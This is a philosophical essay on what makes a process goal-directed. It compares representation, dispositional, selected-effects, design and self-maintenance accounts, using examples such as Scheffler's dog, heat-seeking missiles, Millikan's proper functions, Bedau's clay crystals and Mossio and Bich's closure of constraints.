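A representation can outlast what it represents, or represent something that never existed. A map may show a bridge that fell down last year. Salmon find their home stream largely by its smell, which they learn when young and remember even if the stream dries up. If the fish's goal depends on this memory, we can explain how it is still swimming towards a stream that no longer exists. Likewise, leaving the cave would be the dog's goal because some state of its brain represents being outside and drives the pawing.

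Woodfield started from the human case. According to Okasha's summary, he held that our core concept of a goal involves wanting to achieve something, and that a broader concept covers any process produced by an inner state suitably analogous to wanting. Nagel replied that a tadpole's growth into a frog is plainly goal-directed, though he saw no useful sense in which its genetic material resembles a desire or a belief. Okasha agrees with Nagel about the tadpole. A defender of Woodfield can still say that the tadpole's growth may only look like the pursuit of a goal.

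Tugby reports that Frederick Adams applied the idea to machines. Adams held that a representation of the target guides a feedback system, not signals from the target itself. In a thermostat, the position of the dial may be that representation. If so, 20 degrees is the goal of the heated room that settled at 18, as it was under the feedback definition. It is also the goal of the thermostat jammed at 30, provided that its dial is set to 20.

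The standard objection is that the dial represents a temperature only to the people who read it, since the thermostat has nothing like a mind and cannot represent anything to itself. Adams needs the representation to be literal, because he wants the thermostat's goal to be a fact about the thermostat.

Part of the objection is right. If somebody glues a new scale to the dial, so that the old position for 20 now reads 15, the heater will work exactly as before. The number is there for human readers. But the position of the dial still determines when the heater cuts out, whether or not anybody looks at it. So the thermostat has a setting of its own, though it is still disputed whether a setting is a representation.

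Something doesn't represent a goal merely by determining a system's end state. In the room heated by a tank of water, the water's temperature determines the temperature at which the air settles, and the shape of a bowl determines where a marble comes to rest. But nobody would say that the bowl represents its lowest point to the marble. If determining the end state were enough for representation, the representation view would ascribe goals to all the systems that the feedback requirement was supposed to exclude.

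Okasha's suggestion is more demanding. He says that one way for a system to produce goal-directed behaviour is to represent the goal in an inner state, compare the represented goal with the system's actual state, and then change the actual state to match. The tank room makes no such comparison, because the air acts on the water directly and nothing stands in for the water's temperature. In the thermostat, the sensor's reading stands in for the room's temperature, and it can be wrong, as it was under the warm lamp. This is some reason to say that the thermostat represents how warm the room is and how warm it should be. Anyone who thinks that only minds can represent things will disagree, but they will have to explain what more representation requires.

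Okasha sees an inner representation of the goal as the most promising feature that goal-directed processes might share. The representation needn't be conscious. Cognitive scientists routinely attribute to parts of an organism representations that the organism is not aware of, and he thinks philosophers have made real progress in saying what these are. Inner representation would also explain why deliberate human action counts as goal-directed along with the other processes, since a conscious plan is one kind of representation. Persistence and plasticity don't explain this well, because people often drop a goal when the first attempt fails, and someone who gives up on learning the violin was still trying to learn it.

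Okasha also doubts that the idea covers every case, since only some goal-directed animal behaviour works by comparing an inner state with an actual one. Including the tadpole would require claiming that its genes represent the adult frog, which is more controversial than claiming that a brain represents a place. He concludes that if no such feature unites the processes that biologists and philosophers have called goal-directed, they do not form a natural kind.

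Experiments provide evidence that some animals represent goals. Psychologists make an outcome less rewarding and see whether the behaviour changes. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) describes a rat that has learned to run to water in a maze before the experimenter moves the water. If the rat stops going to the old place after minimal training, psychologists take this as evidence that it represents the goal. A rat that keeps going there is acting from habit. Okasha takes another version from the psychologist Anthony Dickinson, in which a rat learns to press a lever for a reward and conditioning then makes the reward unattractive. If the rat still presses the lever, Dickinson counts the pressing as habit.

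Before the reward changes, the two kinds of rat may behave exactly alike, so the difference between them has to be internal. This supports the representation view as an account of what those rats are doing, but the view would be very narrow as an account of goals in general. Okasha notes that researchers who use "goal-directed" in this sense contrast it with instincts, such as an insect's flight towards light, which Nagel and Mayr would have counted as goal-directed.

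Tugby raises a further worry about circularity. Representations can be about things that don't exist, and philosophers call this aboutness intentionality. If we can explain intentionality only by appeal to goals or purposes, goals can't ultimately consist in representations. This is a problem for philosophers who hope, as Adams did, to explain goals without appealing to ends. Someone who only wants to know what determines the dog's goal can still accept that the dog represents being outside, without explaining what representation is.

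### Directed powers

Things without minds also seem to point towards outcomes that never happen. Kroll (2017), in *Teleological Dispositions*, describes a vase that is disposed to break when struck but melts without ever breaking. While it existed, it was in a state that was in some sense directed at breaking. In the same way, a lump of salt that never gets wet is directed at dissolving. If ordinary dispositions can be directed at outcomes that never happen, then perhaps the dog's goal is no stranger than the vase's fragility.

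Philosophers who call dispositions "powers" usually mean that they are real properties of things, not just shorthand for what the things would do. A power explains why certain conditionals are true, but we don't have to define the power by listing them. This reverses the order of explanation in the analysis of Scheffler's dog. On this view, the dog would leave through an open door because it has the goal, and it can still have the goal if a freak frost makes one of the conditionals false.

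It is harder to say what this directedness is. Martin and Karl Pfeifer argued in 1986 that the usual marks of intentionality fail to distinguish mental states from physical dispositions. Place (1996) observes that anyone who thinks only minds have intentionality must then conclude that those marks are mistaken. In a 2003 book, George Molnar instead held that physical powers literally have intentionality, so that even an electron's charge is directed at its effects in the way a thought is directed at its object.

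Few have followed Molnar. He saw a parallel between thinking of a pint pot as somewhere on the bar, without thinking of it as at any particular spot, and an electron whose landing place physicists can't predict. Tugby, following Alexander Bird, replies that the cases differ because the thought leaves the position out, whereas the electron does land at a definite spot, and only which spot is undecided in advance. Tugby also cites Anna Marmodoro's point that thinking about something doesn't involve any push towards it, while an active power does tend to bring about its effect.

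Kroll drops the comparison with thought and treats the directedness as basic. On his theory, to be disposed to break when struck just is to be in a state directed at the end that one breaks when struck. When something activates the disposition, either the outcome follows at once or a process begins that would lead to it if nothing interrupted. A process that is interrupted was still directed at that outcome. Kroll doesn't talk about goals, but Tugby applies the theory to them. A launched missile has begun a process directed at destroying its target, and a decoy can interrupt that process without changing what it was directed at. Before launch, the missile has the same directedness in a latent form.

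Kroll takes directedness as given and says that the conditional, with its phrase "if nothing interrupted", follows from it. He therefore avoids the circle that arises when such a phrase, like Woodfield's "no obstacles", is used to define directedness. This leaves the central notion unexplained, which Tugby openly accepts.

*Indirect Directness* (McKitrick 2017) questions whether the theory explains even ordinary dispositions. Somebody strikes a glass wrapped in bubble wrap, and it doesn't start to break. Kroll answers that the blow stimulated the disposition without activating it. McKitrick asks what activation is, apart from the start of the breaking. If it is only that, the principle is the trivial claim that when a thing starts to break, it starts to break. If activation is something more, Kroll has to explain why some blows activate the disposition and others don't. That was the original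 difficulty, so in her words he is "relocating, but not solving, the problem".

She also asks what a fragile thing is directed at. If it is directed at being struck and then breaking, then glasses are partly directed at getting hit, which is hard to believe. If it is directed at breaking only once something strikes it, then an unbroken glass on the shelf isn't directed at anything, and that is the case Kroll set out to explain. The same puzzle arises for goals, since a cat waiting at a mousehole is already after a mouse, even though it won't pounce until one appears.

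A power directed at something that never happens also needs something to be directed at. On Tugby's Platonist view, salt is directed towards dissolving as a general type of event, and the type exists even if no salt ever dissolves. He thinks this can cover some impossible goals too. Ehring imagined a man who tries to accelerate a spaceship past the speed of light. No such journey can occur, but Tugby suggests that the type "travelling faster than light" may still exist. He doubts that there are types for logical impossibilities, so he leaves open what to say about somebody who tries to prove a false mathematical conjecture. The representation view handles this case better, because people can have a false conjecture in mind and spend years trying to prove it.

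### Glasses, marbles and missiles

If every power is directed at some outcome, we need to explain why a homing missile has a goal and a fragile glass doesn't. Tugby argues that a goal requires a complex, organised system whose powers are plastic and persistent. Other powers, such as an electron's charge, are directed at ends but not at goals. In his example, a marble rolling across the floor doesn't steer back if someone pushes it off course, whereas a homing missile does.

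The glass fails this test only because it lacks persistence. There are plenty of routes to the same end, since it can break because somebody drops it, hits it, squeezes it or pours boiling water into it. But if somebody wraps it up, it makes no adjustment that would get it broken some other way. Tugby can therefore say that a fragile glass has no goal, which is surely correct.

The marble is harder to exclude, because in a bowl it does correct for pushes. Tugby suggests at one point that goal-directed powers will be those of negative feedback systems, which would rule the marble out. Elsewhere he leans towards accepting a low degree of plasticity and persistence as sufficient. He admits that if the threshold is low, most or even all powers might count as goal-directed, and he leaves the cut-off for others to settle. His account therefore excludes the glass but not the marble, and it takes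 the criteria for doing so entirely from the behavioural accounts. Powers help to explain how a thing can have a goal it never reaches, but not how to decide which tendencies are goals.

It is also not clear that directed powers settle which goal a thing has. The crouching cat has a power to catch mice and a power to drink cream. Tugby says that the goal is whatever a system's characteristic powers are directed towards, but both of these powers are characteristic of cats. He discusses a similar case, a doctor who knows enough to heal people and enough to murder them. He answers that a benevolent doctor has only the power to heal in any immediate sense, and would need a radical psychological change to acquire the power to murder. That is plausible, but it means that the doctor's benevolence determines which power the doctor has, and being benevolent is largely a matter of what one wants. Similarly,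 it is natural to say that the cat's goal is to catch a mouse because it has a mouse in mind.

The decoy is a problem for both views. Suppose the missile homes in on heat and the decoy is a burning flare. The missile has a power to reach strong sources of heat, and a flare is one. If this power determines its goal, then a missile that hits the flare has succeeded. The representation view gives the same result if the missile's circuits register only heat. Most people would still say that the missile missed, because its makers built it to destroy aircraft. Tugby considers it an advantage of his theory that designers' intentions aren't needed to determine a system's goal, but without them it is hard to see why the goal was the aircraft rather than the flare.

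## Goals that come from selection or design

Engineers could build two identical heat-seeking missiles, one to destroy aircraft and one to destroy flares. If each struck a flare, only the second would have succeeded. On selection and design accounts, the missiles have different goals because the engineers built them for different purposes, and living things have goals because of natural selection.

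Frogs snap at small dark things that move, including pellets that experimenters roll past them. A frog's eyes and brain respond to a pellet much as they respond to a fly, so the frog's present state gives little reason to call the fly its target and the pellet a mistake. A stronger reason is that frogs have this reflex because it helped their ancestors catch insects, not pellets.

### Wright's formula

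Larry Wright, who supplied the plankton example, gave the idea its best-known short form in 1973. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, credits Wright's article with redirecting the whole debate and describes much of the later literature as refining it. According to Wright, "the function of X is Z" means that

- X is there because it does Z, and
- Z is a consequence of X's being there.

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound. Having a heart results in both, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts, so only pumping is the function. The formula also covers artefacts. In Tugby's example, people make chairs of a certain kind because such chairs are comfortable to sit on.

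Wright's question also separates cases that the feedback requirement could not. A float valve is in a cistern because it keeps the water level steady. The log in the outlet of the mountain pond also keeps the water level steady, but it is there because it drifted there. Similarly, a marble's return to the bottom of the bowl does not happen because of any effect that earlier returns had.

But Wright's formula, "there because it does Z", is too loose. Christopher Boorse imagined a hose leaking a gas that knocks out the scientist who was about to mend it. The leak persists because it releases gas, so by Wright's formula releasing gas is the leak's function. The formula is also hard to apply to a heart too diseased to pump, since that heart doesn't do Z.

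Selected-effects theory solves both problems by referring to ancestors. Roughly, a trait's function is whatever earlier instances of it did that helped the trait spread. García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2023) reject the theory in *Biological functions are causes, not effects*, but describe it as the most widely accepted of the accounts that base biological function on causal history. The philosophers Ruth Millikan, Karen Neander and Justin Garson have defended versions of it.

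*In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) gives a rough definition of a proper function. A thing has the proper function F if it is a copy, or a copy of a copy, of earlier things that did F partly because of the features it shares with them, and if it exists because they did F. Today's hearts descend from earlier hearts and exist because those hearts pumped. The leak in the hose has no proper function because it is not a copy of anything.

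A thing can also get a proper function from whatever produced it. If a device has the function of bringing about F, and normally does so by making items of a certain kind, then each such item has F as a *derived* proper function. This clause matters for artefacts and human intentions.

Millikan denies that her theory is a version of Wright's. Wright refused to read "because X does Z" as "because things like X did Z in the past". Millikan asks how a fact about what a heart does now could explain why the heart exists now. She also has a different aim. Wright, Boorse and Nagel all objected that natural selection can't be part of what "function" means, because the seventeenth-century physician William Harvey discovered the heart's function without knowing about natural selection. Millikan replies that she is describing what functions turned out to be, not analysing what the word means. Similarly,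 water turned out to be H2O, and people could recognise water long before they knew that.

### Hearts that cannot pump

Doctors call a heart that cannot pump diseased because it cannot do what it is for. Pumping is still its function, so a heart's function can't be just what it does or is able to do. Nor can its function be just what typical members of its kind do, because, as Millikan points out, typical members sometimes fail too. Perhaps most of the displays by which birds try to distract a predator from the nest don't work, but they are still distraction displays.

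A diseased heart also doesn't count as a heart merely because it resembles hearts that work. A piece of driftwood may look exactly like an oar without being one, and a can opener built on a new principle may be a can opener even if it resembles no earlier one and never opens a can. Millikan also distinguishes defective members of a category from borderline ones. A monograph may be a borderline case of a book without being a defective book.

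On the historical view, a diseased heart counts as a heart because of its descent, and it is for pumping because pumping kept its lineage going. Neither depends on what the heart can do now. This gives a clear sense in which a heart that can't pump has failed, though philosophers disagree about whether the standard it fails to meet is a real norm.

Appealing to history also avoids the circularity that undermined attempts to define goals by what an animal would do in ideal conditions. A mouse is disposed to run from a cat in normal conditions, but not under water or just after swallowing cyanide. Millikan takes normal conditions to be roughly those in which running away actually helped earlier mice to survive. They can't be the average conditions for mice, because if somebody sent every mouse but one into outer space, the average conditions would be those of space. They also can't be the best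 conditions for the mouse's survival, because then there would be no cats.

This would not make the conditional about Scheffler's dog true, because dogs have long lived with cold weather and this one would still turn back at the frost. But on Millikan's theory the conditional doesn't have to be true, because an animal's dispositions are only evidence of its purpose.

### From organs to behaviour

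So far this is a theory of functions, and a stag's antlers have a function without having a goal. The obvious way to extend it to goals is to apply it to behaviour. Millikan notes that some verbs, such as "stalk", "flee" and "hunt", classify behaviour by its purpose rather than by what it achieves. A cat can stalk a bird without catching it. On her view, the cat's movements count as stalking because earlier cats caught prey by such movements and left descendants who make them too.

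Millikan contrasts this with Wright's separate formula for goals. According to Wright, an animal does B for the sake of G if B tends to bring about G and occurs because it tends to do so. Millikan asks how strong the tendency has to be, and argues that any answer would be arbitrary. Suppose that dams now block nearly all the rivers that salmon return to. Swimming upstream would hardly ever bring a salmon home, but it would be odd to conclude that salmon had stopped trying to get there. On the historical view they are still trying, because their ancestors reproduced by getting there.

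The extension works less well when an animal responds to one thing and benefits from another, as the plankton do, because selection may then show only the function of the movement. The frog is also a less clear case than it first seemed. In the ponds where frogs evolved, small dark moving things were nearly always food, so a reflex for catching food and a reflex for catching small dark things would have been equally successful. A defender has good reason to say that the goal is food, since catching dark specks spread the reflex only because the specks were nutritious. But food spread the reflex only because well-fed frogs left more offspring, so by the same reasoning the frog's goal in snapping would be to have offspring. The history of selection includes all of these effects, so something else has to determine which one is the goal.

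People also have goals that no ancestor had. Selection for violin playing does not explain why people learn the violin, and some people intend to have no children. Millikan explains such goals with derived functions. Very roughly, the capacity to form intentions spread because intentions helped to bring about what was intended. A new intention therefore has the derived function of bringing about what is intended, even if this would not have helped any ancestor.

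This answer uses the intention's content to identify the goal, as the representation view does, and leaves history to explain why the intention counts as having failed if the person never learns to play. Millikan would deny that these explanations compete, since she also explains content by proper functions. Her proposal is therefore one way out of the circle that worried Tugby, in which goals depend on representations and representations depend on goals. On her view, representations depend on functions, and functions depend on a history of copying that philosophers can describe without mentioning goals.

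New uses of old parts also raise a difficulty for selected-effects theories. Tugby takes from Boorse the example of sea turtles, which dig holes for their eggs with their flippers. Digging is surely a function of the flippers now, whatever they originally evolved for. A selected-effects theorist can reply that turtles have been digging for a very long time, and that those with flippers too weak for the job have presumably left fewer young, so selection has been preserving flippers partly for digging. Recent selection also explains why the eyes of fish that live in permanent darkness no longer have the function of seeing. But the reply doesn't cover the first turtle to dig, which seems to have had a goal in digging before there had been any selection for it.

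### Mayr's programs

In *The Idea of Teleology*, Mayr (1992) explains goals by an inner cause as well as a history. He calls a process "teleonomic" if it "owes its goal-directedness to the operation of a program". He distinguishes these from "teleomatic" processes, which have an end point that follows automatically from natural laws, but no goal. For example, hot iron cools until it reaches the temperature of its surroundings, and a falling stone stops when it hits the ground.

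Mayr defines a program as coded or prearranged information that controls a process and leads it towards a goal. The program contains a blueprint of the end point and instructions for using it. It is material and exists before the process starts, so the future does not have to act on the present. Natural selection keeps adjusting the program according to how valuable the end point is to the organism.

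Mayr distinguishes closed programs, in which the DNA contains complete instructions, from open ones, which take in information during life. Much insect behaviour comes from closed programs. A gosling has an open program to follow a parent, and early experience determines what it follows. Mayr also describes "somatic" programs, which are outside the DNA. When a turkey displays to a hen, a program in its nervous system directs the movements, although genes directed how that system developed.

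For Mayr, the essential feature of a goal-directed process is whatever starts the animal towards its goal. He denies that feedback makes a process goal-directed, though it helps the animal reach its goal more exactly. His view fits a snake's strike, which is too fast for feedback to correct.

One of Nagel's objections was that Mayr's account seems to make radioactive decay goal-directed, since a lump of uranium could equally be called programmed to decay. Mayr replies that every lump of uranium decays by the same laws, whereas programs are highly specific and often unique. Eve-Marie Engels made a similar objection about a stone, which will predictably fall if dropped. Mayr answers that if a falling stone killed somebody in the mountains, Engels would have to say it was programmed to kill that person. This reply is unfair, because Engels's point was about what is predictable, and the death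 was not. Mayr's better reply is that predictability was never his test.

His definitions are also circular. He says a process is goal-directed because a program controls it, and he defines a program as information that leads a process towards a goal. Replacing "goal" with "end point" breaks the circle, but then whether a process is goal-directed depends entirely on what counts as coded information.

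Nagel also objected that the knee jerk is as programmed as anything else in the body, yet seems to have no goal. Mayr accepts that some reflexes are goal-directed, such as the blink that protects the eye, and suggests that the knee jerk may be a useless by-product, like the sound of the heart. But both reflexes depend on nerves that develop under genetic control, so the presence of a program doesn't distinguish them. Mayr distinguishes them on the grounds that blinking is useful and so has a history of selection, which makes selection, rather than the program, his test here for whether a process has a goal.

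Okasha reports two further objections from Nagel. The first is that nobody can observe the program, so our judgements about goals must rest on something else. Okasha replies that this confuses how we find out that a process has a goal with what makes it true. Water had its chemical structure long before anyone could observe it. The second objection is that if Mayr excludes automatic processes, he must also exclude the workings of a clock, which he wanted to include. By 1992 Mayr had in effect accepted this result. He had earlier allowed that artefacts such as loaded dice might be teleonomic, but now called artefacts mere analogues. It is hard to see why, since a missile with an onboard computer clearly has a program, and he says in the same article that biological programs are strictly equivalent to those of information theory and that a program's origin is irrelevant to its definition.

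Okasha himself objects that the genetic program is "at best a metaphor". Genes are essential to all the processes Mayr discusses, but biologists have found that the genome reacts to its surroundings and is not a fixed store of instructions. In many turtles, for example, the temperature of the nest determines whether an egg becomes male or female. Mayr could say that the program contains an instruction for each temperature, much as the gosling's program leaves open which animal it will treat as its parent. Okasha thinks such open programs don't fully answer the objection, because Mayr still assumes that the program starts the process, and the environment often does as much to start it. Without good evidence that a blueprint of the end point exists, calling the genome a program mostly restates that development usually ends in the same way.

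### The purposes of artefacts

Artefacts get their purposes from the intentions of designers and users rather than from selection. A can opener is for opening cans because somebody made it for that, so its purpose is derived, like the alarm clock's. A can opener that came off the production line with a blunt wheel is defective.

The parallel between design and natural selection is imperfect because designers can look ahead. On the selected-effects theory, selection can give a trait a function only after earlier instances have been useful, so a new mutation has no function, even if it will be useful later. The first can opener, however, had a purpose before any can opener had opened a can. Millikan can explain this by saying that the device has a derived function, which comes from its maker's intention. She mentions Christopher Robin, who says that a train brake he has made is a very good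 brake but hasn't worked yet. The joke is that he calls it very good, since it isn't strange to call it a brake before it has worked.

Users can also give things purposes. Millikan distinguishes what a thing is for from what it merely functions as. A rock on a desk may function as a paperweight without being for holding down paper. But if its owner chose it and keeps it for that job, it is natural to say that it now has that purpose, even though nobody made it. A user's purpose may also differ from the designer's, as when somebody buys a chair to prop a door open. There are then two standards of success, and it would be pointless to ask which is the chair's own.

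Design therefore solves the problem of the flare, but it makes it less certain that the missile has a goal. If somebody throws a stone at a window and it hits the wall, the thrower's intention likewise explains why the stone has failed, yet few people would say that the stone had the goal of breaking the window. A designer's intention can set the standard of success for a machine without making the goal the machine's own. This distinction is clearest when a machine departs from its designer's aims.

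### A woodpecker without a past

Suppose scattered molecules happen to form an exact double of a living woodpecker. It hops along a trunk, taps, listens and pulls out grubs, but it has no ancestors and no designer. If purposes come only from history, its heart is not for pumping and its tapping is not for finding grubs. Donald Davidson made this kind of case famous in 1987 with Swampman, a man who comes into existence when lightning strikes a tree.

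Millikan discusses such a double, a human one, and accepts the conclusion. She compares it to fool's gold, which has convinced many people who understood the word "gold". The double has all the marks by which we recognise purposes, but lacks the history that normally produces them. In the real world, nothing so complex has ever existed without the right history, so the marks are a reliable guide, just as litmus paper reliably detects acid even though turning litmus red isn't what makes something an acid. She adds that no part of the double could be defective, because there is no standard it is supposed to meet.

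The comparison with fool's gold is weaker than it looks. Fool's gold differs from gold in its atoms, which explains why it behaves differently in a furnace. But the double doesn't differ from a real woodpecker in any way that affects what it does next. An ornithologist who expected it to leave a barren trunk and try another would be right as often as with a real woodpecker. If goals help to explain what an animal is doing now, the double seems to have them.

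Following Garson, Tugby distinguishes two questions that biologists ask about a trait: why it is there, and what it does for the system that contains it. The double's heart is there only because of a freak accident, so the selected-effects theorist can reasonably say that it lacks a function in the sense tied to the first question. But "what is the woodpecker after?" asks about the bird's present activity, and the double's lack of ancestors is a poor reason for answering "nothing".

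The theory also has an odd consequence if the double breeds. By Millikan's rough definition, its chicks' hearts would have the function of pumping, since they would be copies of a heart that pumped and would exist because it pumped. The double's own heart would still lack that function. Mayr's position on the double is unclear. It has the same DNA and nervous system as any woodpecker, so it should have the same programs if their origin is irrelevant, but he also says that natural selection produces every such program.

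In *A Functional Naturalism*, Nguyen imagines biologists building a living cell, Eve, from lifeless molecules. He chose an example that he expects biologists to make real because many defenders of selected-effects theory have little patience with science fiction. One part of Eve takes in resources and uses them for growth and repair, and Eve would die without it. Nguyen concludes that this part has the function of running the cell's metabolism, although natural selection has never acted on Eve.

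Nguyen uses a second story to answer the obvious objection that the part has this function because Eve's makers intended it. Alice, who has built hundreds of such cells, hits her head and comes to believe that the part for metabolism stores information and the part for storing information runs the metabolism. She still remembers how to put the molecules together and builds Steve, an exact duplicate of Eve. The part that keeps Steve alive still seems to be for metabolism, even though Alice meant it to store information.

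The story shows that a part's biological function can differ from what its maker intended, but it doesn't fully rule out history as the source of that function. Alice repeats a recipe that produced living cells before, and those cells lived because the same kind of part ran their metabolism. A selected-effects theorist could therefore call Steve's part a copy of earlier parts that did the same job. To rule out this reply, Alice would have to be confused about the parts already when she makes her first cell. That is less likely than Nguyen's version, but far more likely than a woodpecker forming by accident.

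### Crystals on a lifeless planet

The case of the double suggests that a thing can have a goal without a history of selection. Bedau (1991), in *Can Biological Teleology Be Naturalized?*, argued that there can also be selection without purpose, using the example of tiny crystals in clay and mud. Futility Closet's *Evolution Without Life* (2022) summarises the example and traces the underlying idea to the chemist A. G. Cairns-Smith.

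When such a crystal grows large enough, it breaks, and the pieces become seeds for new crystals. Each new layer copies the arrangement of atoms in the layer beneath, including its flaws. Flaws can change a crystal's shape, how fast it grows and when it breaks, which all affect how quickly its descendants spread. The crystals reproduce, vary and inherit their flaws, and as a result some kinds outnumber others. Yet, in Bedau's words, "the planet remains entirely devoid of life".

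Suppose that a flaw makes crystals break easily and has become common for that reason. Each instance of the flaw is a copy of earlier ones that made crystals break, and it exists because those crystals broke. By Millikan's rough definition, the flaw is *for* making the crystal break, and a crystal that has it but stays whole is defective. Bedau finds this absurd, because breaking only leads to more crystals and does the crystal itself no good.

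One response is to accept that the flaws have functions. Nguyen cites John Basl and Ronald Sandler as holding that a history of selection is enough for genuine teleology. This is less absurd for functions than for goals, because someone can agree that the flaw has a function without saying that the crystal is trying to break, just as antlers have a function without trying to win fights. If so, selection alone doesn't produce goals, and the theory needs a further condition about what the crystal does.

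The other response is to restrict functions to the parts of living things, which excludes the crystals. Nguyen mentions this option and notes the irony that Bedau himself later defended a view of life on which crystals count as alive. Even with a more usual definition of life, the restriction needs a justification. If copying and selection are all it takes for a trait to be *for* something, it shouldn't matter whether the thing that has it is alive. If it does matter, being alive contributes something to purpose that a history of selection doesn't.

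## Goals that come from self-maintenance

Many philosophers of biology think that a thing has goals of its own only if its activity keeps it in existence. A woodpecker that finds no grubs starves, because it has to eat to rebuild the muscles and nerves it hunts with. Its hunting can therefore go well or badly for the bird itself, whatever anybody else wants from it. On this view, a crystal's tendency to break is not a goal, because the crystal gains nothing by breaking.

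This view also gives a sensible answer about the woodpecker that formed by accident from scattered molecules. The bird has no ancestors, but it has to replace its tissues from the first hour, so it can have the goal of finding grubs straight away. *Organisational teleology 2.0* (Bich 2024) reports a further argument against relying on selection to explain goals. Natural selection can act only on organisms that already keep themselves alive and reproduce. If keeping oneself alive is a way of pursuing a goal, then there were goals before selection had produced anything. This argument has no force against someone who denies that keeping oneself alive is a way of pursuing a goal, so defenders of the view have to show how it could be.

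### Kant's natural purposes

Accounts that ground goals in self-maintenance usually start from Immanuel Kant's *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790). According to Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, Kant thought that organisms and artefacts both have an intricate order that matter would be very unlikely to form by itself. Unlike artefacts, organisms also grow, repair themselves and reproduce. An organism's purpose is intrinsic because its own activity is directed at its growth and survival, whereas the purpose of an artefact such as a knife is derived, or extrinsic.

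Kant explained the difference by how an organism's parts depend on each other, each being both a means and an end for the rest. In a tree, for example, the leaves make the sugar that the roots need to grow, and the roots supply the water that the leaves need. One wheel of a watch turns another but doesn't make or mend it. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* quotes Kant's phrase for a natural purpose, an "organised and self-organising being". Such a being is cause and effect of itself. A tree can be this without existing before itself, because yesterday's leaves fed today's roots and today's roots will keep tomorrow's leaves alive.

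Scholars disagree about whether Kant meant that organisms really have purposes or only that people can't study them without supposing that they do. The philosophers who now call their view "organisational" take the first option and try to turn the idea into a scientific concept.

### Jonas on machines

The philosopher Hans Jonas drew a related contrast in 1953, when he criticized the cybernetic claim that a target-seeking torpedo has a purpose of its own. In Bich's account, Jonas distinguished serving a purpose from having one. A feedback mechanism by itself only serves a purpose. The mechanism that steadies an animal's temperature is different because the animal builds and maintains it, and it helps keep the animal alive.

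For Jonas, nothing is at stake for the torpedo. If its motor stops, it is still a torpedo and somebody can start it again next week, whereas a woodpecker whose heart and lungs stop for an hour can't be restarted. An organism has to keep going to exist at all, so what happens next matters to it. Nahas takes the central idea of the continental philosophers who criticised cybernetics to be that every goal must originate in an agent to whom we can ascribe it. We can tell from the torpedo's steering which ship it will hit, but we can't find such an agent in the steering.

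*Naturalized Teleology* (2023) reports that Jonas grounded the reality of purpose in phenomenology, the study of experience as it is for the one who has it, rather than in biology. In *Projection or encounter?*, Hverven and Netland (2021) reconstruct several steps of his argument. One is that people who deny that there are purposes contradict themselves in practice, presumably because they have a purpose in denying it, and another is that evolution makes it implausible that only humans have purposes. The first step seems right, but it only establishes purposes in people. The second makes it likely that some other animals have them too, but doesn't indicate whether bacteria do. Jonas used metabolism to mark the boundary between things that have purposes and things that don't, and later philosophers have tried to say in causal terms what is special about metabolism.

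### Closure of constraints

The best-known attempt is Mossio and Bich's *What makes biological organisation teleological?* (2014). It starts from the idea of a constraint, a structure that channels a process and remains unchanged by it while the process lasts. A pipe constrains the water flowing through it. An enzyme constrains a chemical reaction by making it possible, and the reaction leaves the enzyme intact.

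Over a longer period constraints wear out. The water in a pipe does nothing to replace the pipe, but the processes inside a cell do replace the cell's enzymes. Mossio and Bich call a system closed when each of its constraints depends on another constraint in the system for its production or upkeep, and the chain of dependence leads back to where it began. ("Closed" refers to this circle, since the system still takes in food and energy.) A much simplified cell shows how it works:

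- The membrane holds the cell's contents together, without which its ribosomes could not work.
- The ribosomes build proteins, including enzymes.
- Some of those enzymes make the fatty molecules that the membrane consists of.

If any of these parts stops working for long, the others decay and the cell ceases to exist. The needs of the other parts therefore determine what each part has to do. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama say that the parts "presuppose" each other's work, and point out that the resulting standard can be quite exact. The liver and lungs depend on the heart to pump at a certain rate, so a heart that pumps too slowly falls short even though it pumps. The system as a whole has the goal of maintaining the conditions it needs to exist.

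The self-maintenance account excludes the equilibrium systems that were counterexamples to Nagel's account. A marble in a bowl settles at the bottom, but being there does nothing to produce or maintain the marble. Bich calls this mere directionality, because the final state is only an effect. A cell's activity keeps it whole, and staying whole is one of the causes of that activity. A thermostat has no goal of its own on this account either, since a warm room doesn't rebuild the thermostat.

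### Degrees of success

Bare self-maintenance is all or nothing, but an animal that is hungry, ill or in danger is doing badly while it is still alive. Di Paolo (2005) raised this difficulty for earlier theories of self-producing systems in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*. Suppose one cell has enough food for an hour and another has enough for a week. If the standard is continued existence, they are succeeding equally, and the first will keep succeeding until it dies, when it no longer exists to fail.

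Di Paolo therefore added a second condition, adaptivity. The system must respond to whether it is moving towards or away from the limits of what it can survive, and act to move away from them. A cell that makes more of its energy-carrying molecule, ATP, when its supply runs low meets this condition. Its response depends on how close it is to breakdown, so in a sense its state can be better or worse before it reaches the limit.

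Bich, one of the two philosophers behind the 2014 account, has come to a similar conclusion. He now thinks that closure by itself leaves no room for mistakes, because a system is either alive, and so has achieved its goal, or not alive. An account based on closure alone also gets the biology wrong. Cells don't run all their processes all the time, but divide only at certain moments and make particular proteins only when they need them. Some constraints must therefore act on other constraints. For example, an enzyme called a kinase can switch other enzymes on or off when a signal molecule is present. Bich calls this regulatory control and makes it a condition of having goals in the full sense. A system that only rebuilds its parts still has a goal, but it must also regulate them to actively pursue that goal.

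Bich writes that cells "make decisions" and "evaluate" their circumstances, meaning only that their chemistry switches between alternatives depending on conditions. But a cell can switch to the wrong alternative. The misplaced blood clot of Hill and colleagues can be explained in the theory as this kind of error, since clotting is a regulated response.

### Flames and hurricanes

If self-maintenance is enough for having a goal, then a candle flame has the goal of burning and a hurricane has the goal of blowing, because both keep themselves going by their own activity. The flame melts wax and turns it to vapour, which fuels the flame. A hurricane draws its energy from warm sea water: moist air rises and its vapour condenses, giving off heat that drives the air higher. The pressure below falls and pulls in more wind, which picks up more moisture from the sea. Some hurricanes keep going this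 way for weeks.

Physicists class such things as dissipative structures, patterns that form and persist while energy flows through them. Bich admits that the original account had no principled basis for including or excluding them, and says that the revised one excludes them. He gives several reasons, some better than others. One is that dissipative structures depend entirely on outside conditions. But the woodpecker also depends on outside conditions, such as a supply of air and grubs, so this is at most a difference of degree. Another is that they contain only one constraint, with no division of labour among parts. That is plausible for a whirlpool but less so for a hurricane, which has distinct regions where air flows in near the sea, rises around the eye and spreads out at the top.

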